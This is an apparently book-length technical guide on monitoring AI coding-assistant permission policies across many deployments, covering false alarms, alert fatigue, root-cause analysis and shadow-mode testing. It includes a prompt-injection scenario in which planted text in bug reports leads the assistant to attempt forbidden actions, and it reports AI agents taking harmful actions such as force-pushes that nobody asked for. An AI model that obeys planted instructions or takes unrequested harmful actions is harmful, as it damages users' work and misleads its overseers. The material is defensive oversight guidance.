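Requiring a second alarm the next week would remove roughly eight of the ten false alarms in the example fleet, but every real fault would last at least a week longer. In that fleet, a deployment with 300 attempts reaches the 0.1% limit at 31 denials, and a working deployment that has just reached it has about an 18% chance of reaching it again the next week. The requirement would remove nearly all false alarms if they came only from chance, but many come from deployments with unusual users or deliberately strict settings, which will be just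 as unusual a week later.

### When an alarm is worth a check

If nobody investigates an alarm, the expected loss is the chance of a fault times the loss that a repair would have avoided. A check costs the same whether or not it finds anything. The analyst should therefore investigate when

chance of a fault × loss avoided > cost of the check.

If a check costs $50 and finding a fault avoids a loss of $1,000, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 5%. A fault in Deployment A could cause a loss of about that size in two weeks. Suppose A's counts cover one week and each unnecessary denial wastes ten minutes of a developer's time, worth $12.50. A had 39 more denials than expected, which would cost about $490 a week.

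With these figures, checking the 14 alarms costs $700 and avoids $4,000 in losses. The team would break even at 19 false alarms for every true one, but it shouldn't keep lowering the threshold until it reaches that ratio. Suppose a lower threshold raised the detection rate from 80% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. On average, the monitor would find 0.5 more faults and raise 40 more false alarms. About 8% of all alarms would be true, which is still above the 5% needed to break even, but only 1.2% of the additional alarms would be. The team would spend about $2,000 checking those additional alarms to avoid a $500 loss.

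The rule also applies to deployment C, which had 60 more denials than expected but an ordinary denial rate. About 27% of working deployments have a rate at least as high, so the chance that C has a fault is no more than about 0.2%. Even if a fault there went unnoticed for ten weeks and cost $7,500, a check would save no more than about $15 on average.

The answer changes a great deal with the action.

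| Fault | Loss avoided | Chance of a fault that justifies a $50 check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy wrongly blocks listing files | $100 | 50% |
| The policy wrongly blocks pushing code | $1,000 | 5% |
| The policy no longer blocks deleting production data | $100,000 | 0.05% |

For the harmless action, an alarm with a 29% chance of being true isn't worth a separate check. For the dangerous one, the chance needed to justify a check equals the base rate, so checking every deployment would pay for itself even without an alarm. The loss avoided by a check is less than the full damage, because the AI system may never attempt the harmful action. If the damage would be $1 million and there is a 10% chance that the system attempts the action before someone else finds the fault, the loss avoided is $100,000.

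Suppose one of the 400 deployments has lost its block rules and has no denials in 300 attempts. About 24 working deployments would also have none by chance, so each of the 25 has a 4% chance of being the faulty one. Checking all 25 would cost $1,250, or $50 each. If the lost rules only protected against a $1,000 loss, the expected loss would be $40 per deployment, and the team could leave all 25 alone. If they protected against a $100,000 loss, the expected loss would be $4,000 per deployment, and the team should check them all. Testing each deployment by attempting a harmless action that the policy should block would cost even less.

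These chances depend on a base rate that nobody knows when monitoring begins. The team can estimate it by recording what each check finds and by checking a few randomly chosen deployments that raised no alarm.

### How people respond to repeated alarms

The rule assumes that people investigate the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson doubted this because studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people lose faith in a device if half of its alarms are false. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection at the time, so Axelsson's use of the figure was an educated guess.

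Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security workers and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's computers. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Most of the false alarms were what another analyst called "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity is legitimate. For example, one customer's sales of "drop tables", apparently a kind of folding table, set off an alarm for database attacks because the same words are part of a command that deletes data.

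Monitoring denial rates will also produce alerts with harmless causes. The healthcare manager who stopped auto mode from approving messages would cause one every time the monitor ran. Unannounced changes can cause them too. One security team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool, which neither they nor the networking team sitting next to them knew about.

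Ignoring alarms can have serious consequences. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews can't show how often this happens, because the sample was small and managers helped recruit the participants. An earlier interview study, by Kokulu and colleagues, found that security workers did not consider false alarms a major problem. The studies may disagree partly because people differ on whether benign triggers count as false alarms.

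*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that fewer than 1% of bedside alarms at a children's hospital needed action, and that nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond. A slow response isn't necessarily careless when so few alarms need action, but it delays help for the patients who need it.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 drug warnings shown to 112 clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of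 patients a clinician saw made no difference.

Acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over time, which is evidence against the idea that people simply get used to an alert. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues only observed existing practice, so the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that a monitoring team should start by removing repeated alerts.

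In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people review an AI system's actions by paying 1,053 testers to do coding tasks with Claude Code. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

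The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. They also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic used the results to support making its own product the default.

We can't use the 13.6% figure to estimate how many alerts an analyst would miss, because an analyst's situation differs from that of a developer approving prompts. A prompt interrupts a developer who wants the action to go ahead, and approving it is the quickest way back to work, whereas an analyst has no blocked task and investigates alerts as part of the job. A developer can also see hundreds of prompts a day, nearly all for routine commands, while an analyst may see a dozen alerts a week, each selected because something looked unusual.

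People can be much more critical when a decision looks important. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users probably just wanted a different plan, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

### When a false alarm weakens a sound policy

In most kinds of monitoring, a false alarm wastes time and attention. Here it can also lead someone to loosen a policy that was working as intended, because they assume that a high denial rate means misconfiguration.

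*How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) examines a similar problem outside AI, where administrators had to restore access that a system had denied. Many changed settings by trial and error until the denial went away, and often granted too much access. The researchers regard poor feedback from the software as a fundamental cause. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that 38.1% of the fixes in that study granted too much. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, where people may be more likely to post difficult problems, so the share could be lower in everyday work.

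Shen and colleagues also gave 32 administrators six real problems of this kind. The administrators made 27 fixes that granted too much access when they had the software's ordinary log messages, and one when the researchers had added details about the denial to the messages.

In *Multiview* (2023), the same researchers gave 20 professionals and graduate students five problems, some with a diagnostic report and some without. The report, which listed possible fixes and what else each would permit, reduced the share of insecure fixes from 44% to 2%. In one problem, a student volunteer couldn't open this year's university applications. Four of the ten participants without a report added the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, which also had access to financial records. The researchers were testing their own tool in both experiments, but the improvements were large.

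Users of AI tools make similar changes. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Auto mode suspends these broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

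All the problems in these experiments began with a denial that really was a mistake. After a false alarm there is nothing to fix, so any loosening removes protection that the owner wanted. We can include this risk in the rule for investigating:

*P* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *P*) × *w* × *H*.

Here *P* is the chance of a fault, *L* is the loss avoided, *C* is the cost of the check, *w* is the chance that checking a sound policy leads someone to loosen it, and *H* is the resulting loss. With the same $50 check and $1,000 loss, suppose *w* is 10% and *H* is $2,000. The chance of a fault needed to justify the check rises from 5% to 21%. If better diagnostic information reduced *w* to 1%, that threshold would fall to about 7%, and more alarms could be worth investigating.

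Software can also list what a proposed fix would newly allow. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes tests that do this for web servers, so the administrator can check the list before applying the change.

### What missed alarms cost

Requiring stronger evidence before investigating leaves more faults in place. If the policy blocks too much, the direct cost is lost work, such as the $490 a week in deployment A. Users may also respond by turning off the checks. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks. A misconfigured policy could have the same effect, especially if it wrongly treats an action as data exfiltration, because the user then has to leave auto mode or run the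 command by hand.

This can also hide the fault. Suppose half of A's pushes move to a mode without the classifier, and the log still counts them as attempts. A's denial rate falls from 15% to 7.5%, below the 10.3% alarm limit for a deployment of its size, even though nobody has repaired the policy. A monitor should also track the share of sessions in each mode and raise a separate alarm when unchecked sessions increase.

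Users who leave auto mode for manual approval may lose protection too. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the manual-approval sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

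A fault that makes the policy too permissive can last much longer. Shen and colleagues note that users report denials but rarely complain about having too much access, so excess permissions can go unnoticed for months until an attacker exploits them. Complaint counts therefore understate these faults, and a team that sets its alarm threshold by comparing complaints with false alarms will pay too little attention to unusually low denial rates.

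### Ways to reduce the load

Statistical limits on chance alarms don't prevent alarms with benign causes or repeated alarms for the same fault. The simplest way to reduce repeats is to group alarms by likely cause. If 20 deployments load the same faulty policy file, the team should receive one alarm that lists all 20. The software can group alarms by the rule behind the denials, the policy version and the date the rate changed. If one deployment's rate changed on a different date from the rest of its group, the team should check it separately, because grouping could hide an unrelated fault.

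A clinician who took part in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted this kind of grouping, with a single alert when all of a patient's blood test results were back.

When an owner confirms that a setting is intentional, the team can mute the alarm for that rule in that deployment, but muting can hide a real problem. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care*, a nurse described a colleague who missed a sudden fall in a patient's blood pressure because the alarm had been silenced. A mute should expire after a few months, or sooner if the settings change, and it should cover only the rate that the owner confirmed. If the owner accepted a 30% denial rate for email, a rise to 60% should still trigger an alarm.

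Severity tiers separate urgent alarms from the rest. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms within 11 seconds and low-severity ones within 132 seconds. It took 4.8 more alarms an hour to delay the response to low-severity alarms by one second, and 128 more an hour to delay the response to high-severity alarms by the same amount. A heavier load thus mostly slowed responses to the less urgent alarms. Tiers work only if few alarms are classed as urgent, so an alarm's tier should depend on the loss a fault could cause, not on how unusual the denial rate is.

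Evidence that tiers solve the problem is limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reviewed tiers for medical alerts, mandatory explanations for dismissing serious alerts, and software that learns which alerts to suppress. Each had proved feasible only in single-site studies. Learned suppression seems risky for denial-rate alerts, since software trained on what analysts ignore could learn to suppress alerts about faults they overlook.

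A quick automated screen can reduce the number of cases that people have to read. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that does this for AI agents. Simple statistical and machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A slower analysis then assesses each flagged session and produces a verdict with a written explanation, and a third stage examines individual tool calls. The service works from logs, so it doesn't slow the agents down, but those logs must include the text of prompts and responses.

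Suppose a loose screen catches 95% of the five faults and wrongly flags 1% of the other comparisons, or about 100. An AI reviewer then examines each flagged case for $0.50, keeping 90% of the real faults and dismissing 95% of the false alarms. People receive about nine cases, of which four are real. The total cost is about $520, compared with $700 for checking the original 14 alarms, and slightly more faults reach a person. These results depend on the reviewer having information the screen lacked, such as the denied commands and the owner's stated intentions. With only the same denial rates, it would probably repeat many of the screen's mistakes.

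A weekly digest is usually enough for faults that cause little damage each day. It delays an investigation by three or four days on average compared with an immediate alarm, which costs about $25 for a fault that loses $50 a week and about $245 for deployment A. The digest should rank cases by expected saving, the chance of a fault times the loss avoided, so that a team with time for ten checks makes the ten most valuable ones. A missing block on a dangerous action shouldn't wait for the digest, because a single attempt could cause the whole loss.

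## Finding the cause and correcting the policy

An alarm shows that a deployment's denial rate is unusual, but not why. Deployment A had 45 denials in 300 attempts to push code, when 6 were expected. The difference could have several causes, each of which would produce a different pattern.

| Explanation | Where and when denials rise | Which requests the policy denies |
|---|---|---|
| Local misconfiguration | In one deployment, usually after a change to its settings | Ordinary requests that peers' policies allow |
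| Faulty shared policy | In every deployment that loaded the same file or release | Ordinary requests, mostly under one rule |
| Changed model or tool | In deployments that moved to the new version, with no change of policy | Familiar tasks that the model now attempts in a different way |
| Emerging edge case | In several deployments, often gradually | A new and legitimate kind of request |
| Different users | In one deployment, from its first day or since a new team joined | Kinds of requests that peers' policies also deny, in larger numbers |
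| Attack | In a few accounts, or in sessions that read the same outside text | Harmful actions, often nearly identical |
| Logging fault | At a change in the logging software | No particular kind, and the log disagrees with other records |

Two explanations can be true at once, so one test is rarely enough to find the cause. It makes sense to start with tests that need only the counts already in the log. Replaying requests takes more work because it needs their text, and human review usually takes the most.

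### Where the denials are concentrated

A logging fault is easy to rule out if another system keeps its own count. The code host records every push it receives, so the analyst can compare the host's count with the number of allowed pushes in the log. If A had made 2,000 pushes and the log had lost 1,700 of the allowed ones, A's true denial rate would be 2.25% instead of 15%.

If the counts agree, the analyst can break down A's denials by destination, model, user and the other recorded fields. Suppose two of the fields look like this.

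| Field | Value | Attempts | Expected denials | Actual denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | The company's new code host | 200 | 2 | 40 |
| Destination | Everywhere else | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 | 250 | 5 | 38 |
| Model | Other models | 50 | 1 | 7 |

Claude Opus 5.5 made 83% of the attempts, so it would have most of the extra denials whatever their cause. Its share of them, 33 of 39 (85%), is therefore little evidence that the model is responsible. The new code host is more informative, because it accounts for 89% of denials, compared with an expected 33%.

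Bhagwan, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *Adtributor*, describe a Microsoft tool that makes this distinction when advertising revenue changes unexpectedly. It calculates each value's "explanatory power", which is its share of the total change, and its "surprise", which measures how far its share differs from the forecast. If *p* is a value's expected share and *q* its actual share, its surprise is

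½ × (*p* × log₂(2*p* / (*p* + *q*)) + *q* × log₂(2*q* / (*p* + *q*))).

The sum of this quantity over all the values of a field is 0 if every share is as expected and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. For A, the sum is about 0.25 for destination and 0.0002 for model, so the analyst should look at the destination first.

In a test on 128 alerts, Bhagwan and colleagues counted the tool as correct in 95% of cases, compared with only 20% for a version that ignored surprise. The 95% is generous, because the tool could list three possible answers and the right one did not have to come first. The tool finds only where a change is concentrated, so people still have to work out why it happened. In one case, it traced a fall in revenue to a single web browser, and engineers then found a mistake in a configuration file. In another, it traced a fall in advertisements per search to searches such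 as "papal election", on which few advertisers bid. Users had started searching for something new, and nothing was broken.

The cause may also lie in a combination of values. Bailis, Gan and colleagues (2016), in *MacroBase*, give the example of a phone app that drains the battery only when one version of it runs on one type of device. MacroBase searches for such combinations with the risk ratio, which for denials is

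(denial rate with the attribute) / (denial rate without it).

A's pushes to the new host have a denial rate of 20%, and its other pushes have a rate of 5%, so the risk ratio is 4, above MacroBase's default minimum of 3. The ratio also helps exclude attributes that are merely common. In an example from Bailis and colleagues, iPhone 6 devices make up 56% of the abnormal records but 88% of the normal ones, so their risk ratio is only 0.18.

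Ten fields with 20 values each contain 200 single values and 18,000 pairs, so some will have high denial rates by chance. Even a strict threshold can leave several values to check. A test query in *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* (2018) searched for values with at least 30 times the overall rate of abnormal records and returned 19. To check whether a pattern found in one week's data is due to chance, the analyst can test it on the next week's data.

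### Whether the denials started at a recorded change

If A's denials began within hours of an edit to its settings, the edit is an obvious suspect, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was the cause, because large systems change so often that some change comes shortly before almost any fault. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud service had more than 300 software rollouts a day, and that about 45% of its server clusters received more than one in a day.

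Gandalf, the system that monitors these rollouts, measures how long after each update faults occurred. A fault counts towards blaming any update the machine received shortly before the fault, and against blaming any it received shortly after. Faults soon after an update carry the most weight. Gandalf also checks what share of the machines with the fault had received the update, and rules the update out if the share is too low.

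Counting the faults that occurred before a change prevents the common mistake of blaming the change for faults it didn't cause. On more than 200 clusters, faults appeared after an operating system update, but they had also appeared before it. The cause was defective firmware, the software built into the hardware.

The same method works for denials if deployments receive a policy release on different days. If each deployment's denial rate rises just after it receives the release, the release is the likely cause. If all the rates rise on the same date, a change to the vendor's classifier is the more likely cause.

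Delays make the cause harder to find. Gandalf detected one fault more than 32 hours after the update that caused it. In another case, an update deleted a folder that nothing needed at the time. A later update failed when it tried to use the folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to that update instead of the earlier one. Over eight months, 92.4% of Gandalf's alerts about updates to the machines that run customers' programs were correct, and no faulty update of this kind caused a serious outage.

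An owner's opinion is useful evidence, but it can be wrong. One Azure team insisted that its update was unrelated to a fault and got the update released despite Gandalf's warning. When the fault reappeared at the next stage, the team investigated and found that the update had caused it.

Suppose A's denials began on 3 November, the day the company moved its repositories to the new code host. Nobody had edited A's policy that month, and its list of trusted destinations still named the old host. A search of the policy's change history would miss this cause, so the analyst also has to look at changes in the systems the policy describes.

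*Rex* (Mehta, Bhagwan et al., 2020) describes a tool for preventing such omissions. Rex learns from months of edits which files engineers usually change together, and warns an engineer who changes one but not the other. In one case, an engineer renamed a service but forgot to update the file that assigned firewall rules to it. Without Rex's warning, the rules would not have applied to the renamed service. Mehta and colleagues credit Rex with improving 4,926 changes across 360 Microsoft code repositories in 14 months. They tuned it to catch as many omissions as possible, so it also makes unnecessary suggestions. A similar tool could have reminded A's administrator to update the trusted list when the company registered its new host.

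### Whether the requests or the rates changed

A deployment's denial rate can rise even if the policy treats every type of request as before. At the fleet's denial rates of 1% for routine pushes and 11% for external ones, a team whose pushes are 90% routine has an overall rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%.

If the team takes on a project with outside partners and only half of its pushes are now routine, the rate becomes

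0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 11% = 6%.

The rate has tripled although no rule has changed. Adjusting for the mix explains differences between deployments, and the same calculation can explain a change over time within one deployment. For each type of request, the analyst calculates two effects and then adds them up over all types:

mix effect = (new share − old share) × average of the old and new denial rates

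rate effect = (new denial rate − old denial rate) × average of the old and new shares.

The next table shows three ways for the overall rate to rise from 2% to 6%.

| Change | External share | Routine denial rate | External denial rate | Mix effect | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More external pushes | 50% | 1% | 11% | 4 points | 0 |
| Stricter treatment of routine pushes | 10% | 5.44% | 11% | 0 | 4 points |
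| Both | 20% | 4.75% | 11% | 0.8 points | 3.2 points |

In an example from Bhagwan and colleagues, the average price of an ad click fell by 22.5%, although no advertiser paid less per click. The average fell because an advertiser with expensive clicks received fewer of them and one that paid nothing received more.

In A, the mix of routine and external pushes did not change. The denial rate for routine pushes rose from 1% to about 15% (41 of 270), while the rate for external pushes was 13% (4 of 30), close to the usual 11%. This pattern fits a misconfiguration better than a change in the users' work.

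A large mix effect doesn't prove that the denials are correct. The policy may have denied 11% of external pushes by mistake all along, and the new project may just have made the mistake more harmful. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the requests. If "external" includes a new kind of push that the policy usually denies, the external denial rate will rise, and a change in the requests will look like a change in the policy.

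### Replaying requests under another policy

Replaying a request means giving it to a policy again and recording the decision without carrying out the action. The analyst can separate the effects of policy and users by replaying A's requests under a peer's policy and the peer's requests under A's. If only the policy or only the users are responsible, the denial rates might look like this.

| Cause | A's requests, A's policy | A's requests, peer's policy | Peer's requests, A's policy | Peer's requests, peer's policy |
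|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's policy | 15% | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| A's users | 15% | 15% | 2% | 2% |

The peer has to use its AI system for the same job. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a safeguard for Uber's customer-facing AI agents that checks each request and response against lists of what that agent is for. They tested it by giving one agent requests that were valid for another, which the safeguard should block. A travel agent's policy should deny a bank transfer, so that denial would not show that a bank's policy was wrong to allow one.

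The analyst should also replace the name of A's code host with the peer's equivalent before replaying the request. The peer's trusted list doesn't contain A's host, so the peer's policy might deny A's pushes even if both policies were sound. If the peer's policy allows the push after the replacement, the fault probably lies in A's list of trusted destinations.

When a policy uses a language model, the same request can get different decisions on different runs. Suppose each of 40 denied pushes had only a 50% chance of being denied. Replaying them under the same policy would produce about 20 denials, which would look like an improvement. The analyst should therefore compare the peer's result with a fresh run under A's policy. The classifier also uses the user's earlier messages, so a replay without them may produce a different decision.

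If the replay suggests that A's policy is the cause, the analyst can find the responsible setting by copying groups of the peer's settings into A's policy. If the two policies differ in 16 settings and only one is responsible, halving the set of candidates each round finds it in four rounds. This method can fail if two settings cause the denials together.

### Fixed test requests

Replayed requests come from real work, so they change from week to week. A fixed set of test requests with known correct decisions makes a policy's results comparable across dates. The set should include ordinary actions the policy should allow and harmful ones it should deny.

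If the policy starts to deny test requests that it used to allow, and its settings are the same, the classifier behind it has probably changed. If the test results are the same but the denial rate has risen, the users' requests have probably changed, or the model now attempts the same tasks differently. The analyst can check for a change in the model separately, by giving the old and new models the same tasks and comparing the actions they attempt. Test requests can also show that the log is losing records, for example if the analyst sends 100 and the log contains 60.

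These tests are still needed when a configuration file passes validation. For example, a file whose `soft_deny` list omits `"$defaults"` is valid but removes the built-in protections. Sun, Cheng and colleagues point out that tools that examine only configuration values miss common kinds of faulty changes, such as those that break hidden constraints. They propose tests that exercise the configuration change itself.

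Test requests only reveal faults that someone thought to test for. A's test set would have missed the problem if the routine pushes in it still went to the old host. Adding a few recent requests each month keeps the set up to date, and keeping the original ones allows comparison.

### Blind review of denials

None of these tests shows whether the denials were wrong. Pal and colleagues explain that block rates, and disagreements between a policy in use and one in shadow mode, only identify examples to investigate. If a new policy disagrees with the current one on 3% of requests, it could be right in all of those cases or in none of them, and both policies could make the same mistakes on the other 97%. To estimate an error rate, someone has to judge whether individual decisions were correct.

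At Uber, a more capable model judges whether each sampled request should go ahead. It sees the request and the description of the agent's job, but not the safeguard's decision. Cases where it disagrees with the safeguard go to an independent review, along with a sample of the cases where they agree. Without that sample, the review would miss every error the two models share.

Human reviewers should not know the policy's decision either, because it could influence their own. A reviewer who sees only denied requests knows that the policy stopped each of them, so the sample should also include allowed requests. The reviewers also need a written statement of what the owner intended the policy to do.

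Suppose A has 90 denials in two weeks. Reviewers read a random sample of 50, mixed with 50 allowed pushes, and judge 40 of the denials to be wrong. An estimated 80% of A's denials are therefore wrongful, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 89%, so most are mistakes even at the low end. At 80%, A has about 36 wrongful denials a week, close to the 39 extra denials that set off the alarm.

The interval assumes that the 50 denials are independent. If many are retries of the same push, one reviewer decision settles several of them, and the true uncertainty is larger. Sampling at most one denial per session avoids this problem, but it measures the share of sessions rather than of denials.

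The result also needs a comparison with similar deployments. If reviewers judge 15 of 50 denials there to be wrong, the share is 30%, with an interval of 19% to 44%, and A's 80% is clearly worse. If the share at those deployments were also 80%, the review would point to a fault in the shared policy or the classifier.

### Misconfiguration or emerging edge case

A misconfiguration usually starts with a setting change in one deployment and affects ordinary requests. An emerging edge case usually appears in several deployments and affects a new kind of request that the policy was not written to handle, even when installed correctly. An administrator can fix a misconfiguration locally, but an edge case usually calls for a change to the shared rules.

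An edge case can be too small to see in any one deployment. Suppose developers in 30 of the 400 deployments start using the assistant to publish digital signatures for their software to a new public registry. Each of these deployments makes 12 signature pushes a week, and the policy denies 60% of them. If a deployment makes 300 pushes a week in total, its denial rate rises from 2% to only 4.3%, well below the 10.3% alarm limit. But across the fleet, the policy denies about 216 of the 360 signature pushes each week, and anyone who grouped denials by type of request would easily see the problem.

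Nobody can define a category in advance for a kind of request they did not foresee. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for finding categories in the data without people reading each conversation:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
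3. A standard algorithm groups the similar summaries.
4. A model writes a title and description for each group.
5. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any description that still contains private information.

An analyst can colour the groups by their share of refusals to see which kinds of request are refused most often. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each group with how concerning another model judged it to be. Groups with many flags but little cause for concern included advice on job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. The same method could show that denials are concentrated in pushes to the new registry.

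Clio costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations and sorted 94% of a set of artificial conversations into the correct categories. But it is poor at finding rare problems, and its minimum group size could hide an edge case that only a few users have encountered. Tamkin and colleagues treat its output as a lead to investigate, not as a basis for automatic action. Their published results on how people use Claude also exclude business customers. The summaries need protection too, because *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that planted chats can defeat Clio's privacy layers.

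The usual signs of misconfigurations and edge cases can mislead. In a staged rollout, a faulty shared policy might reach 20 deployments in the first week and 80 in the second, so the denials spread gradually, as they would with an edge case. An edge case can look local, like a misconfiguration, if only one company has adopted a new tool. A's misconfiguration began without any change of settings and affected pushes to a host that was new to the policy.

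An investigator can separate most of these cases by asking whether a correctly configured peer would deny the same request, after any names are translated, and whether such requests were common before the denials began.

| | The request was already common | The request is new |
|---|---|---|
| **The peer's policy allows it** | Local misconfiguration | Local settings that nobody updated, as in A |
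| **The peer's policy denies it too** | Faulty shared policy or changed classifier | Emerging edge case, even with only one adopter |

During a staged rollout, the comparison should use a deployment that still has the old version, because a peer that already has the faulty release is also misconfigured. The table also applies only if the denials are wrong. If reviewers judge them correct, the new kind of request may be an attack.

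### Attacks that raise the denial rate

When someone uses an AI system to attempt harmful actions, the policy denies them, so a higher denial rate shows that the policy is working. The denied requests often come from a few accounts or have nearly the same wording. Tamkin and colleagues found many accounts using an identical, complex prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. Bhagwan and colleagues describe a rise in searches that engineers traced to a bot because the searches shared a browser identifier and came from a small range of internet addresses.

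An attacker may also want to cause denials. A coding assistant reads web pages, bug reports and other people's code, any of which can contain planted instructions. If the instructions lead the model to attempt a forbidden action, the policy denies it. Auto mode pauses after three denials in a row, so an attacker could interrupt a team's work without any harmful action succeeding. The denials could also lead an administrator to think the policy is too strict, and loosening it would help the attacker.

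The analyst can check whether the assistant read the same outside document in the affected sessions. If it read the same bug report shortly before most of the denials, the analyst can run the task in an isolated test environment with and without the report to see whether the text caused them. If it did, the right response is to remove the text or stop the assistant from reading it, and to leave the policy unchanged.

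Planted text can also affect the diagnosis, because a model that summarises or judges denials may follow instructions inside them. A person should therefore read some of the original requests before anyone loosens a rule.

### Making the narrowest change

The cause determines who should change what. If one deployment is misconfigured, its settings need to change, but a fault in the shared policy requires a new release. An edge case that the shared rules don't yet cover may justify an exception with an end date. If the users do riskier work and the denials are correct, the policy can stay as it is, and the analyst should compare the deployment with more similar ones.

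In A, about 36 denials a week are wrong, and all of them involve the new code host. Suppose the other nine are right, and four of those are force-pushes to the new host that no user asked for. Any of three changes would remove the wrongful denials.

| Change | Wrongful denials removed | Rightful denials also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Add the new host to the trusted destinations | 36 | 0 |
| Allow every push to the new host | 36 | 4 |
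| Allow every push | 36 | 9 |

The first change is the best because it corrects the wrong information and keeps the rule against force-pushes. All three would stop the alarm, so you can't tell from a lower denial rate which one the administrator chose.

Making a policy stricter can also cause it to block more legitimate messages. In Pal and colleagues' tests, adding a list of forbidden requests to a list of permitted ones meant that the safeguard let through 2% of unacceptable messages, down from 4.7%, but blocked 8.2% of legitimate ones, up from 3.6%. Any correction should therefore be tested for both kinds of error.

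### Testing the correction in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the corrected policy makes decisions on live requests, but only the current policy's decisions take effect. Over a week of A's 300 pushes, the current policy might deny 45 and the corrected one 9. The list of decisions that differ is the most useful result. If all 36 are ordinary pushes to the company's own host, the correction is working as intended. If the list includes a push to an unknown host, the change is too broad.

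Shadow mode can't show how the AI system will respond to the new decisions. After the current policy denies a push, the model may try again, and each retry appears as a separate request. If the 36 denials are three attempts at each of 12 pushes, the corrected policy will allow the first attempt at each push and the other 24 attempts will never happen. A will then have 276 attempts instead of 300. When the new policy is stricter, shadow mode can undercount attempts, because shadow denials don't lead to retries.

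Uber tests each new version of its safeguard before and during shadow mode. Pal and colleagues use three sets of examples: clear cases that every version must get right, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of real traffic. They keep the examples that prompted a change separate from those that test it, because otherwise a rule that fitted only the known mistakes would look like a success. They also keep similar conversations on the same side of this split, so a near-copy of a known mistake can't end up in the test. Software can propose changes, but a person must approve each version before it takes effect.

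### Releasing the correction in stages

After shadow mode, Uber enforces the new version on a limited scale. It uses the same saved copy of the policy at every stage, so nobody can accidentally release something different from what the team tested. If the new version causes problems, the team stops the release and keeps or restores the old one.

A local correction such as A's needs little more than this. A change to a shared policy could affect all 400 deployments, so it should go to a few of them first. Azure's updates pass through several small test environments, then regions with light use, then busier ones. Li and colleagues report that Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the suspicious updates it found before they reached general production. Faults that appeared later usually came from settings specific to one region. The first group of deployments should therefore include different kinds of customers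 and settings, and each stage should last long enough to include weekly work.

The final check is that wrongful denials have fallen and rightful ones have continued. The fall is easy to see in A, where the count should drop from 45 to about 9 within a week. Confirming that the rightful denials continue is much harder. If A normally has nine a week, it will have four or fewer by chance in about 5% of weeks, so a low count could mean either a quiet week or that the corrected policy now allows requests it should deny.

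The administrator can get a faster answer from a fixed set of test requests, by trying 20 harmful pushes, including force-pushes to the new host and uploads of dummy data to an unknown one, and checking that the policy still denies them all. If it does, and the 20 were a random sample of harmful pushes, the policy could still be allowing up to 14% of such pushes, at 95% confidence. With 100 test requests and no misses, that limit falls to 3%.

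## Incidents in which some deployments failed far more than others

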